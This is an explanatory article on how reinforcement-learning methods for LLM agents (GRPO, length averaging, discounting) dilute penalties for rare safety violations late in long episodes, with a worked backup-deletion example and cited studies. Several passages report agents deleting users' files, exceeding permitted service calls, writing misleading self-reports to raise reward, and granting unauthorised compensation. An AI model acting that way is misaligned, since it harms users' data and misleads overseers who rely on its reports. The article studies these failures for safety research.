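# Training AI agents by reinforcement learning against rare safety violations late in long episodes

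## How agents are trained on outcomes, and what a late violation is

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database, which it operates by writing text in an agreed format. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually each attempt receives a single score at the end, which measures whether the agent completed the task. An agent can complete the task but, along the way, delete a directory it should not have deleted or send data to a service that the user had ruled out. If such a violation is rare and occurs dozens of steps into a long attempt, its effect on training depends on how the training method distributes the final score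 across the agent's actions.

### What happens in an episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. It starts with an instruction, such as to fix a bug in a code repository. The model writes an output, typically some reasoning followed by a tool call such as a shell command. The software around the model runs the command and returns the result. The model then reads the instruction, its earlier output and the result, and writes again. One output and its result make up a step. Steps repeat until the model submits its work or hits a limit. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes an episode as a sequence $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$, where $o_0$ is the instruction, each $a$ is an output of the model and each later $o$ is a reply from the environment. Many papers call the episode a trajectory or rollout, and the step a turn.

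Agent episodes have become long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports episodes of 10 to more than 100 steps that routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in total (a token is a word or a piece of one). One software-engineering setup in the survey averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens. These token counts include the tools' output. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to resolve issues in code repositories. One training run took 455,362 steps over 9,600 episodes, or about 47 steps each. On two test sets, the models they compared averaged roughly 80 to 120 steps per episode and wrote 25,000 to 47,000 tokens themselves, not counting tool output.

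Episode length also depends heavily on the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, ran several models on the same 113 programming tasks. In one pass through the tasks, Kimi K3 took 13,001 steps, or about 115 per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna took 6,020, or about 53 per task.

The outcome reward is a single score for task success, given at the end of the episode. Liu and colleagues use its simplest form, in which a verifier such as the task's test suite checks the final result, and the episode receives 1 if the result passes and 0 if it does not. Tests are easy to run, and nobody has to judge a hundred intermediate steps. However, the score does not show which of those steps helped, which did nothing and which did harm.

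### From one score to an update

The rule that turns scores into changes of the model's weights is the policy gradient. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward that a model with weights $\theta$ earns, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gives to the token $a_t$ after the preceding text $s_t$. The index $t$ now counts tokens, since language models produce their outputs one token at a time. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make this token more probable. The factor $A_t$, called the advantage, sets the size and sign of the move, so a token becomes more probable in that context if its advantage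 is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Lambert shows, and makes the estimate far less noisy. It also lets failed episodes contribute to the gradient when success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Subtracting a positive baseline gives a failed episode a negative advantage, so the update makes the tokens the agent generated in it less likely.

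Only the model's own tokens appear in the sum. The probability of an episode is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens and the environment's probabilities for its replies. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's weights. Tool results sit in the same text as the model's writing, so the training code has to mask them out of the loss. Liu and colleagues do this, and *TRACE* (2026) describes the same division. If an agent runs a command that removes a directory, the update uses the tokens of the command but not the shell's output.

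What remains is to find a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes it from the other attempts at the same task. The training samples a group of $G$ episodes from one instruction, scores each of them, and computes for episode $i$

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of that episode. An episode that beats its group's average gets a positive advantage, and one that falls short gets a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale, at least roughly. GRPO also limits how far an update can profitably move a token's probability, and standard implementations average the loss over each episode's tokens, but neither changes the sign of the advantage.

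Every token the model wrote in episode $i$ then receives the same $A_i$. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, identify this as the method's weakness for agents, because it does not distinguish between steps. Cui and colleagues describe the problem this creates for learning the task. A successful episode may contain pointless exploration or a change that temporarily broke working code, and a failed one may have located the bug correctly. Training makes the good steps of a failed episode less likely along with the bad ones. Cutting the episode into pieces does not fix this by itself. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a phone-operating agent on single steps because whole episodes are too long to process as one sequence, yet each step still inherits the advantage of its episode.

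### What counts as a violation

A violation is an action that breaks a stated or plainly implied safety rule, whether or not the task succeeds. A late violation is one that occurs only after many steps. The final state of the files or the database may show no trace of a violation, so Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, defines compliance over the entire history of an episode. In one of Shen's examples, a user revokes permission to use an external service and later restores it for public data only. An agent that resumes its earlier workflow may send restricted data to the service and still finish the task correctly. A later repair does not cancel a violation either. If an agent publishes software based on an outdated test report and then renews the report, publishing the software was still a violation, even though the final state looks in order.

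Destructive commands are the most familiar case for coding agents. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and turned off the protective sandbox. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI noted that coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the episode.

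Newer models do this less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which the model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so it is impossible to tell from this figure how much the grading contributed. But as violations become rarer, fewer training episodes contain one to learn from.

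How outcome training treats a violation depends on what the violation does to the outcome reward.

Some violations raise the reward. Shen built tasks in which an agent can finish the job within the rules but can always earn more reward by breaking them. In one, the agent has a limited number of calls to an external service, but can get more real work done by exceeding the limit. In another, the agent reports on its own repairs, and a misleading report scores better than an honest one. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with GRPO on the task reward alone. Useful output and unauthorised use both rose on the service task. On the reporting task, scores approached the maximum while the actual repairs got worse. When a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, 97.9% of the attempts on a service task broke the rules profitably after 128 updates, even though the instructions stated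 the rules explicitly. Because Shen designed the temptation into these tasks, the result shows how readily an agent learns a profitable violation during training, but not how often ordinary tasks offer one.

Other violations leave the outcome reward unchanged. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call the rules broken in these cases outcome-neutral. Examples include checking a precondition before acting, not repeating a request that the other side has just refused, and reading a record before changing it. In their experiments with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, agents trained on outcomes alone learned to solve the tasks but broke such rules in nearly every episode. On a benchmark of real shell commands, the 4-billion-parameter model solved only about 12% of the tasks and averaged 3.7 violations per episode. The label "outcome-neutral" is slightly inaccurate, since Li and Shi also note that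 breaking these rules often improves apparent success. Skipping a check saves a step, which can help when the episode has a limit. In practice, the line between these violations and violations that increase the reward is blurred.

Finally, a violation can lower the outcome reward. An agent that wipes the home directory halfway through a repair will probably fail the tests, and outcome training then discourages the deletion even if no one wrote a safety rule, though it also discourages everything else the agent did in that episode.

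The first two groups are the worrying ones, and there is some evidence that they occur in capable models. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 episodes in which GPT-5, handling airline customers, earned the full reward of 1.0 but an automated judge flagged a breach of procedure. On inspection, 30 were real breaches, including unauthorised compensation and misstated cancellation rules. Not all of these are safety violations in a strong sense, but they show that an agent can earn the full outcome reward while doing things the operator has forbidden.

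### Eight attempts at one task

For example, a coding agent might make eight attempts at one task, the group size that Liu and colleagues use. Each attempt runs for 60 steps of about 200 tokens each, or about 12,000 tokens. That is fairly short compared with the figures above, and real attempts would vary in length. Four attempts pass the tests, but one of those four deletes a backup directory at step 52, perhaps to tidy up. The tests don't check the backups, so the deletion doesn't affect the score.

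The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a failed one has an advantage of −1.

| Attempts | Tests | Backup directory | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | deleted at step 52 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | passed | intact | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | failed | intact | 0 | −1 |

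(Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator, which turns 1 into 0.94 and changes nothing else.)

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot-control models, would count the first row as an unsafe success, separate from the safe successes in the second row. GRPO on the outcome reward treats the two rows alike. The tokens of the deletion command get an advantage of +1, the same as the tokens of the bug fix, and the update makes both more probable. If a failed attempt looked at the backups and left them alone, the tokens of that step still get −1. The effect would be larger on a harder task. If the deleting attempt had been the only success among the eight, its advantage would have been about +2.6.

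The effect over many groups is somewhat different from the effect in this one. If a deletion has no effect on success, the other actions the agent might have taken at step 52 earn the same reward on average. Making those actions more probable makes the deletion less probable, and over very many groups these changes cancel out. Outcome training therefore doesn't consistently favour or discourage such a violation. The agent keeps whatever habits it brought to training, plus chance changes that depend on which attempts happened to pass. Those chance changes matter for a rare action, because a training run may sample it only a handful of times. If the deletion had also freed disk space that the build needed, the changes would no longer cancel out, and training would consistently favour it.

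Changing the baseline or the group size does not fix this, because the reward is the same with and without the deletion, so training cannot learn about the deletion from it. Training has to add a signal about safety. Even then, the deletion occurs only at step 52, in 200 of 12,000 tokens, and in one episode out of eight. Does the surrounding data reduce a late violation's influence on training, and do any of the proposed remedies restore that influence?

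## How a violating step loses influence on the update

Suppose a monitor notices the deleted backup directory in the example above and takes 1 point off that attempt's score. The group then has three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The deleting attempt's advantage falls from +1 to about −0.77, and the update now makes the deletion command less likely. It also makes the other 59 steps of the attempt less likely, which suggests that the deletion gets only a sixtieth of the penalty's effect. Whether that is true depends on how the training code averages the loss. (A batch may also contain no violation at all, and a small penalty may drown in the task reward, but those are separate problems.)

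### What harmless steps leave unchanged

Let $V$ be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if it does not. Let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty, and $g_k$ the gradient of the log-probability of everything the model wrote at step $k$. If the training code simply adds up the losses of all tokens, the penalty's average contribution to the update is

$$-\lambda \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}[V g_k]$$

with one term for each step.

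After step 52, $V$ is 1 whatever the agent does next. For any fixed history $h_k$, the average gradient of a step is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k \mid h_k] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_k) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_k) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) uses this identity to show that rewards earned before an action contribute nothing to that action's expected gradient. The same holds for a penalty that an earlier action has already made certain. In a single episode, the update does lower the probability of what the agent wrote at step 53, but over many episodes such changes cancel, for the same reason that outcome training does not consistently favour or discourage a deletion that has no effect on success.

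The agent's choice at step 52 determines $V$. The term for this step is $-\lambda$ times the gradient of the probability of deleting, regardless of how many steps the episode has.

Earlier steps can contribute to a violation. Suppose the agent's plan at step 2 included clearing out old files. If that plan made the deletion more likely, the term for step 2 is not zero, and training correctly makes such plans less likely. This may prevent more harm than discouraging one command. If nothing the agent could have written at an early step would have changed the chance of a deletion, the term for that step is zero.

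Padding an episode with harmless steps therefore adds terms that average zero and does not change the term for the deletion. GRPO's group baseline changes this very little. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that including an episode's own score in the group mean multiplies the expected gradient by $(N-1)/N$ for $N$ episodes, which is 7/8 for eight episodes of any length.

### Noise from the other steps

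A batch contains a limited number of episodes, so terms that cancel on average do not cancel exactly. If the steps' gradients are about the same size and point in unrelated directions, the squared size of their sum is about the sum of their squared sizes. The gradients of the other 59 steps therefore add up to a vector about $\sqrt{59} \approx 7.7$ times as large as the deletion's gradient.

He, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for tokens in *VL Norm*. If each token contributes a similar variance and tokens are uncorrelated, the variance of an episode's gradient grows in proportion to the episode's length. To check this, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times and measured, in part of the model's last layer, how far each answer's gradient was from the average. The squared distance rose in proportion to the answer's length. Mathematics answers contain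 no tool calls, and the steps of an agent episode may resemble one another more than these assumptions allow, so 7.7 is a rough figure.

In a model with billions of weights, unrelated gradients are nearly at right angles, so most of the noise changes other behaviour at random and does little to undo the correction to the deletion. But training code commonly caps the size of the whole gradient. When the cap applies, most of the capped gradient is noise, and the deletion's gradient is about $1/\sqrt{60}$, or 13%, of its size.

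More episodes reduce the problem because the signal from $m$ deleting episodes grows in proportion to $m$, while the noise from their other steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. The two are equal at about 59 deleting episodes. The task reward also adds noise in every episode, including those without a violation.

One comparison in *ProCredit* comes close to measuring how much this noise hurts training. Ma and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across simulated apps, where success is judged by executable tests. After every step, the training code reran the tests and rewarded the step according to the change in the fraction that passed. One variant gave every step the episode's total score. ProCredit added a second term for each step that counts only the reward still to come. By the identity above, leaving out rewards already earned doesn't change the direction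 of the expected gradient for a task, so the methods should differ mainly in noise.

ProCredit completed more tasks than the shared-score method on the standard test set, by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. It was also ahead at all three sizes on a harder test set. Repeated runs of the shared-score method varied by up to about 4 points, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but all six favor ProCredit. These runs used about 10,000 training episodes each and measured task success, not safety. Rare violations provide far fewer examples than ordinary task progress does, so noise probably hurts learning from violations more.

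### Dividing by length

So far, the loss has been a plain sum over tokens. Most training code divides this sum, and Lambert lists three common divisors. In the formulas below, $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss of token $t$ in episode $i$, $L_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in that episode, and $G$ is the number of episodes. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO from 2025.

| Rule | Loss | Weight of a token in a 2,000-token episode, relative to one in a 12,000-token episode |
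|---|---|---|
| Per episode (GRPO) | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | 6 |
| Per token over the batch (DAPO) | $\frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i L_i}$ | 1 |
| Fixed maximum length (Dr. GRPO) | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_{\max}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | 1 |

Some sources omit the constant $L_{\max}$. For example, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes Dr. GRPO as a plain sum over tokens, which changes only the overall scale.

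Under the per-episode rule, the estimate of a sixtieth is right. The deletion's 200 tokens make up 1/60 of the loss in a 60-step episode, 1/120 in a 120-step episode, and 1/10 in a ten-step one. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) derives the general result that, for episodes with the same advantage, a token's weight is inversely proportional to the length of its episode.

Length averaging also changes the training objective. Dividing an episode's loss by $L_i$ has the same effect as dividing its advantage by $L_i$, so training improves the average score per token instead of the average score. An agent can then reduce the penalty for a violation by not committing it, or by writing more in the same episode. If the deleting attempt runs to 24,000 tokens instead of 12,000, its advantage of −0.77 counts for half as much per token. Because the steps after the deletion affect the episode's length, their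 contributions to the update no longer cancel out, and training favours those that prolong the episode.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, identified this bias as a possible reason models' responses grow longer during training. It found the same division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO, an older method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when training used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

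The effect can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened incorrect answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 281 tokens to 295 over 100 training steps, while correct answers stayed at about 212. The bias can also shorten outputs if short ones tend to score well. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, a model lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, its shorter lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, so length averaging pushed it towards listing fewer objects.

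### The dispute over which rule is biased

Researchers disagree about which of these rules makes models long-winded. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes the problem to dividing by each response's length and prefers averaging over all tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, prefers dividing by length, because long responses dominate the batch when the average is over all tokens, and the model learns to ramble.

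Part of the dispute is about what "biased" means. A constant divisor is unbiased relative to the policy gradient because it rescales every token equally. Averaging over all tokens in the batch is nearly unbiased when the batch is large, since one episode hardly changes the total token count. Dividing by each episode's own length is biased because it gives tokens in longer episodes less weight.

In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead use the standard that episodes with positive and negative advantages should have the same influence per episode. Under the per-token rule, the group with longer episodes has more influence, so if failed episodes are longer than successful ones, training mostly lowers probabilities. The plain policy gradient has the same imbalance, so the imbalance isn't a departure from the correct gradient, but it may still make training unstable.

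Their remedy averages over tokens within each side and then combines the two averages:

$$J_{\mathrm{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_{+} + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_{-}$$

Here $k$ is the number of episodes with a positive advantage, and $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{-}$ are the token averages over the episodes with positive and negative advantage. If the four failed attempts in the example had 2,000 tokens each and the deleting attempt had 12,000, a token of the deletion would weigh three times as much as under the per-episode rule, and the same as a token of a failed attempt. Its weight would still fall if the penalised episodes grew longer.

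Huang and colleagues compared the rules on two small models and two sets of mathematics problems. Broadly, averaging per token worked better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging per episode worked better for Qwen3-1.7B. The two rules differed by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points at the best point of training and by 0.8 to 2.7 points at the end. Balanced Aggregation was usually best or close to it. To explain the results, they argue that per-episode averaging does badly when response lengths vary widely, and that per-token averaging does badly when negative responses are much longer than positive ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) supports the point about varying lengths. Per-episode averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same question varied greatly in length, and stable on a model whose answers varied less.

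He et al. instead conclude that per-episode averaging has less noise relative to its signal than the other two rules. Their method, VL Norm, keeps GRPO's inverse-length weights but rescales them so that they always add up to the same total. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO reached the same accuracy in 375 steps with VL Norm as in 1,000 steps without it.

The method is described as unbiased on the assumption that gradients from short and long responses are independent measurements of the same quantity. This assumption fails for late violations, because a ten-step episode provides no information about what the agent does at step 52. Weighting by inverse length gives the least weight to long episodes, which are the only ones that contain the violation. The method has a setting that restores some weight to long responses, but using it increases noise.

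The choice of rule hardly matters in some runs. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only its correct answers or only its incorrect ones. The length bias should be strongest in these cases because nothing offsets it, but removing it changed scores on mathematics tests by less than 2 percentage points. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the bias minor in GRPO because positive and negative answers push length in opposite directions and roughly balance. They found a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates by whole response instead of by token. GSPO made a model's responses steadily shorter under settings in which GRPO lengthened them.

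These results cover average accuracy and average length on single-response problems. Opposing pressures toward shorter and longer responses may keep the average length stable, but a deletion at step 52 of a long episode still loses weight in the update. The accuracy tests wouldn't detect that loss, because it affects only a few tokens in a few episodes.

The averaging rule named in the configuration file may also differ from the one the code applies. Long episodes often do not fit into memory together, so the code processes the batch in small pieces and adds up the gradients. Lambert warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long sequences. If each piece contains one episode and the code averages over the tokens in that piece, the result is the per-episode rule, even if it is labeled a token average. An episode of 131,000 tokens, like those in the software-engineering setup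 above, could easily fill a piece by itself. Dividing by the token count of the full batch avoids the problem.

### Discounting a late penalty

Many reinforcement learning methods reduce the credit that a step receives for rewards far in the future. They multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step that separates it from the action. The return of step $t$ is then

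$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward or penalty at step $k$. Plain GRPO has no discounting, since all steps share one advantage. Lambert reports that almost all training of language models on human feedback uses $\gamma = 1$, but expects that discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose steps are separate decisions.

In the example, how much of the penalty is lost depends on when it arrives and which step it should discourage. The table gives the fraction that reaches the deletion at step 52 and the plan at step 2.

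| Discount factor | Penalty at step 52: reaches the deletion | Penalty at step 52: reaches the plan | Penalty at step 60: reaches the deletion | Penalty at step 60: reaches the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

A penalty attached to the deletion applies to that action at full strength, but with a discount factor of 0.95, training barely discourages the plan that led to the deletion. Discounting shrinks the penalty relative to any reward the agent earns soon after step 2, such as credit for partial progress, but not relative to the reward for finishing the task, which is also discounted.

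Methods that train a critic, a second model that predicts future reward, can have a similar problem even with $\gamma = 1$. Generalized Advantage Estimation, the usual way to combine a critic's predictions with actual rewards, weights a prediction error $l$ tokens ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, where $\lambda$ is a setting of the method, not the size of the penalty. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common value for $\lambda$, which makes the weight fall below 1/25,000 over a 200-token step. Shen and colleagues show that an exact critic makes up for this, because its prediction changes as soon as the agent does something that raises the risk. But a critic that has seen only a handful of violations will probably not predict them well.

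Ma and colleagues measured how discounting affects agents that work in many steps. They prove that inserting a step that changes nothing lowers the return of every earlier step by $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. They call this reduction a length tax, and at $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 5% of that value per extra step.

In groups from actual training where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time with $\gamma = 0.95$, depending on the model. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) lowered that share to between 5% and 16%. Agents trained with discounting took fewer steps and completed fewer tasks. Removing discounting raised ProCredit's completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for the three model sizes. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter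 model averaged 24 steps and a 10% success rate with discounting, compared with 31 steps and 19% without.

The experiments did not measure safety, but the length tax is relevant to it in two ways. First, Li and Shi's rules require steps that leave the environment unchanged, such as checking a precondition or reading a record before changing it, and discounting discourages these steps. Second, discounting slightly rewards an agent for delaying a violation. If the agent inserts an idle step between the plan and the deletion, the plan receives 5% less of the penalty.

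### Which losses more data can cure

With a constant divisor and no discounting, a late violation keeps its full influence on the update, on average, and the remaining problem is noise. More episodes would solve this in principle, but if the deletion occurs in one episode in 1,000, collecting 59 episodes that contain it takes about 59,000 episodes. Cui and colleagues' run on software issues had 9,600 episodes, and at that rate about ten would contain a deletion. Training on an advantage for each step could reduce the noise without more episodes, if the step scores are accurate.

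More data does not correct for length averaging or discounting. In a batch of a million episodes, the ratio between short and long episodes is still six to one and 0.08 of the penalty still reaches the plan, so a larger batch only estimates the wrong gradient more precisely. Raising the penalty doesn't change these ratios either, because it raises the penalty for early violations in short episodes by the same factor.

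A developer can easily remove both biases by dividing by a constant and setting $\gamma$ to 1, but this makes the update noisier. According to He and colleagues' analysis, dividing by a constant gives a higher ratio of noise to signal than per-episode averaging. Without discounting, each step's return also includes more of the random events that follow it. A developer who removes the biases may therefore need more violating episodes before the correction stands out from the noise.

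## Whether violations really come late in an episode

In the running example, the agent deletes the backup directory at step 52 of 60, but nothing so far shows that real violations come that late. The worry about late violations often combines two claims. One is that a long episode has more steps at which the agent can go wrong. The other is that each step gets riskier as the episode goes on, so that step 52 is riskier than step 2. If every step is equally risky, short episodes contain the same mistakes at the same rate per step, and a developer can train on short episodes instead. If the risk comes from something that builds up only in long episodes, training on short ones can't teach the agent to avoid it.

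The hazard rate $h_k$ separates the two claims. It is the chance of a first violation at step $k$, if none has happened before. The chance of at least one violation in $n$ steps is

$$P(n) = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - h_k)$$

If the hazard is 0.1% at every step, 1.0% of 10-step episodes and 5.8% of 60-step episodes contain a violation. About half of the first violations in the 60-step episodes fall after step 30, even though the agent is no more dangerous at later steps than at earlier ones. If the hazard instead climbs steadily from almost zero to 0.2% at step 60, about 5.9% of the 60-step episodes contain a violation, but three quarters of the first violations fall after step 30. These two agents would get nearly the same score on a benchmark of 60-step episodes that reports only how many contained a violation.

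Even a plot of violations by step can mislead if it mixes tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and take 10 steps, with a 0.05% chance of a first violation at each step, while the other half are hard and take 60 steps, with a 0.2% chance. The average chance is about 0.125% over the first ten steps and 0.2% afterwards, because only the hard tasks are still running. The curve rises even though no task gets riskier as it goes on. The curve can also fall if the agent is much more likely to break the rules in some tasks, because it tends to do so early in those, and the episodes still clean at step 40 come mostly from the safer tasks. To isolate the effect of position, an experiment has to hold the task fixed.

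### Rules stated many messages earlier

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents behave after long and short conversations, using 103 tasks involving files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each task has four versions with the same tools and rule. The history is either long or short, and the user either repeats the rule at the end or leaves the agent to remember it. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. In the long versions, a harmless conversation follows, partly about Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus architecture, before the user asks the agent to resume the task. The long conversations run to 56–160 messages and about 6,000 tokens.

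The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule, for five of the seven models.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
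| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

For GPT-5.5, the combination of a long history and a rule the user did not repeat raised violations about twelvefold, while neither alone raised them. GHOST (Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns) is a stricter count of cases in which the agent completes the task safely when the rule is repeated but breaks the rule in the matching run without it. The GHOST rate was 11.5% of pairs for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%) and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, is a partial exception, since it often broke the rule after a long history even when the user had just repeated it.

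Restating the rule later in the episode reduced violations in one test, which supports the explanation that the models lose track of it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues built a system that stores safety rules as the user states them and adds the relevant ones to a later request. This alone cut Qwen3.5-4B's violation rate from 31.1% to 4.3%. With a second layer that checks each action before it runs, GPT-5.5 had no violations.

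This is good evidence that position can matter when the task stays the same. However, the agent gets at most five model calls after the final request, so its violations come late in the text but after few actions. Six thousand tokens is also short compared with the 131,000-token software episodes described earlier. And the agent's own work on a task might remind it of a rule, or distract it from the rule more than small talk about architecture does. The experiment varies the amount of text between the rule and the action, which is usually large at a high step number. If that amount of text causes late violations, a developer could train against them by placing a long history before a short task, without long chains of actions.

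### What the GHOST theorem implies

The same paper proves a bound on the chance of avoiding a violation in very long runs. Suppose that at the $k$-th opportunity to break a rule, the hazard is at least $\epsilon_k$ if the agent has not broken it yet, and let $S_n = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_n$. The chance of getting through $n$ opportunities without a violation is then at most $e^{-S_n}$. If $S_n$ grows without limit, this bound goes to zero, so a violation is certain to happen eventually. The opportunities need not be independent.

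The theorem holds even for a hazard that falls in proportion to $1/k$, from 0.1% at the first opportunity to 0.05% at the second and 0.033% at the third, because the sum of the hazards still grows without limit. The sum grows so slowly, though, that the chance of a violation is only about 1.4% after a million opportunities. If the hazard falls faster, the conclusion can fail. Shen, Zhang and colleagues give the example of hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. An agent with these hazards has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule.

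So the theorem concerns the first claim, that chances accumulate, and applies to endless runs. It also counts opportunities rather than steps, so an agent that reads files for 50 steps and then issues two delete commands has had two opportunities to delete the wrong thing.

The paper offers a possible mechanism for the second claim, that hazard rises with length. A model divides its attention among all the tokens in its context, so more text may leave a smaller share for the rule. That share does not necessarily shrink, because added text also changes how strongly the model attends to everything else. The experiment did not measure attention.

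### Four turns and ten turns

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested the effect of letting the same scenario run longer. In their benchmark, one model plays a user who pushes the agent towards a violation and adapts to what the agent has done. Each turn is one message from this user and one tool call or answer from the agent. The main tests allow at most four turns. They repeated the test with a limit of ten turns for 180 scenarios and five agent models, keeping the agent model and instructions the same for each scenario.

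The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4% (p = 0.035). Most of the rise came from one of the 16 risk categories, long-horizon instability, in which errors accumulate over a workflow and the agent skips the final consistency checks. Unsafe episodes in that category rose from 22 to 28 out of 35. Objective drift, in which the agent gradually swaps its original goal for another, stayed at 22 out of 35, though it might also be expected to get worse with length. The other 14 categories together rose from 34 to 39 out of 110.

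A constant hazard would have produced a much larger increase. A rate of 43.3% over four turns corresponds to a hazard of about 13% per turn, which would make 76% of ten-turn episodes unsafe. Part of the gap arises because episodes can end before the ten-turn maximum. Differences between scenarios probably explain more of it, since the agents that give in easily have mostly done so by turn four. The comparison provides no evidence that the hazard rises after turn four. The increase is also uncertain, because it amounts to a net 11 episodes and human annotators agreed with the judge model's labels only 78% of the time.

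Jia and colleagues also came fairly close to plotting violations by step, by marking the first unsafe decision in each of 170 unsafe episodes. In 93 of them (54.7%), it came in the first two turns. A constant hazard of 13% per turn and a limit of four turns would give about 57%, so the hazard looks roughly flat over this short range. Even for long-horizon instability, 8 of 14 failures started in the first two turns.

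The timing varied by type of violation. In all five cases of dangerous action execution, the category most like the deleted backup directory, the violation came after turn two, typically once the agent had made some preliminary checks. The violation also came after turn two in all four cases where the agent carried on after being told to stop. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that the worst actions come late because the agent has to do other things first. If so, the hazard rises because the opportunity arrives late, not because the agent becomes less careful.

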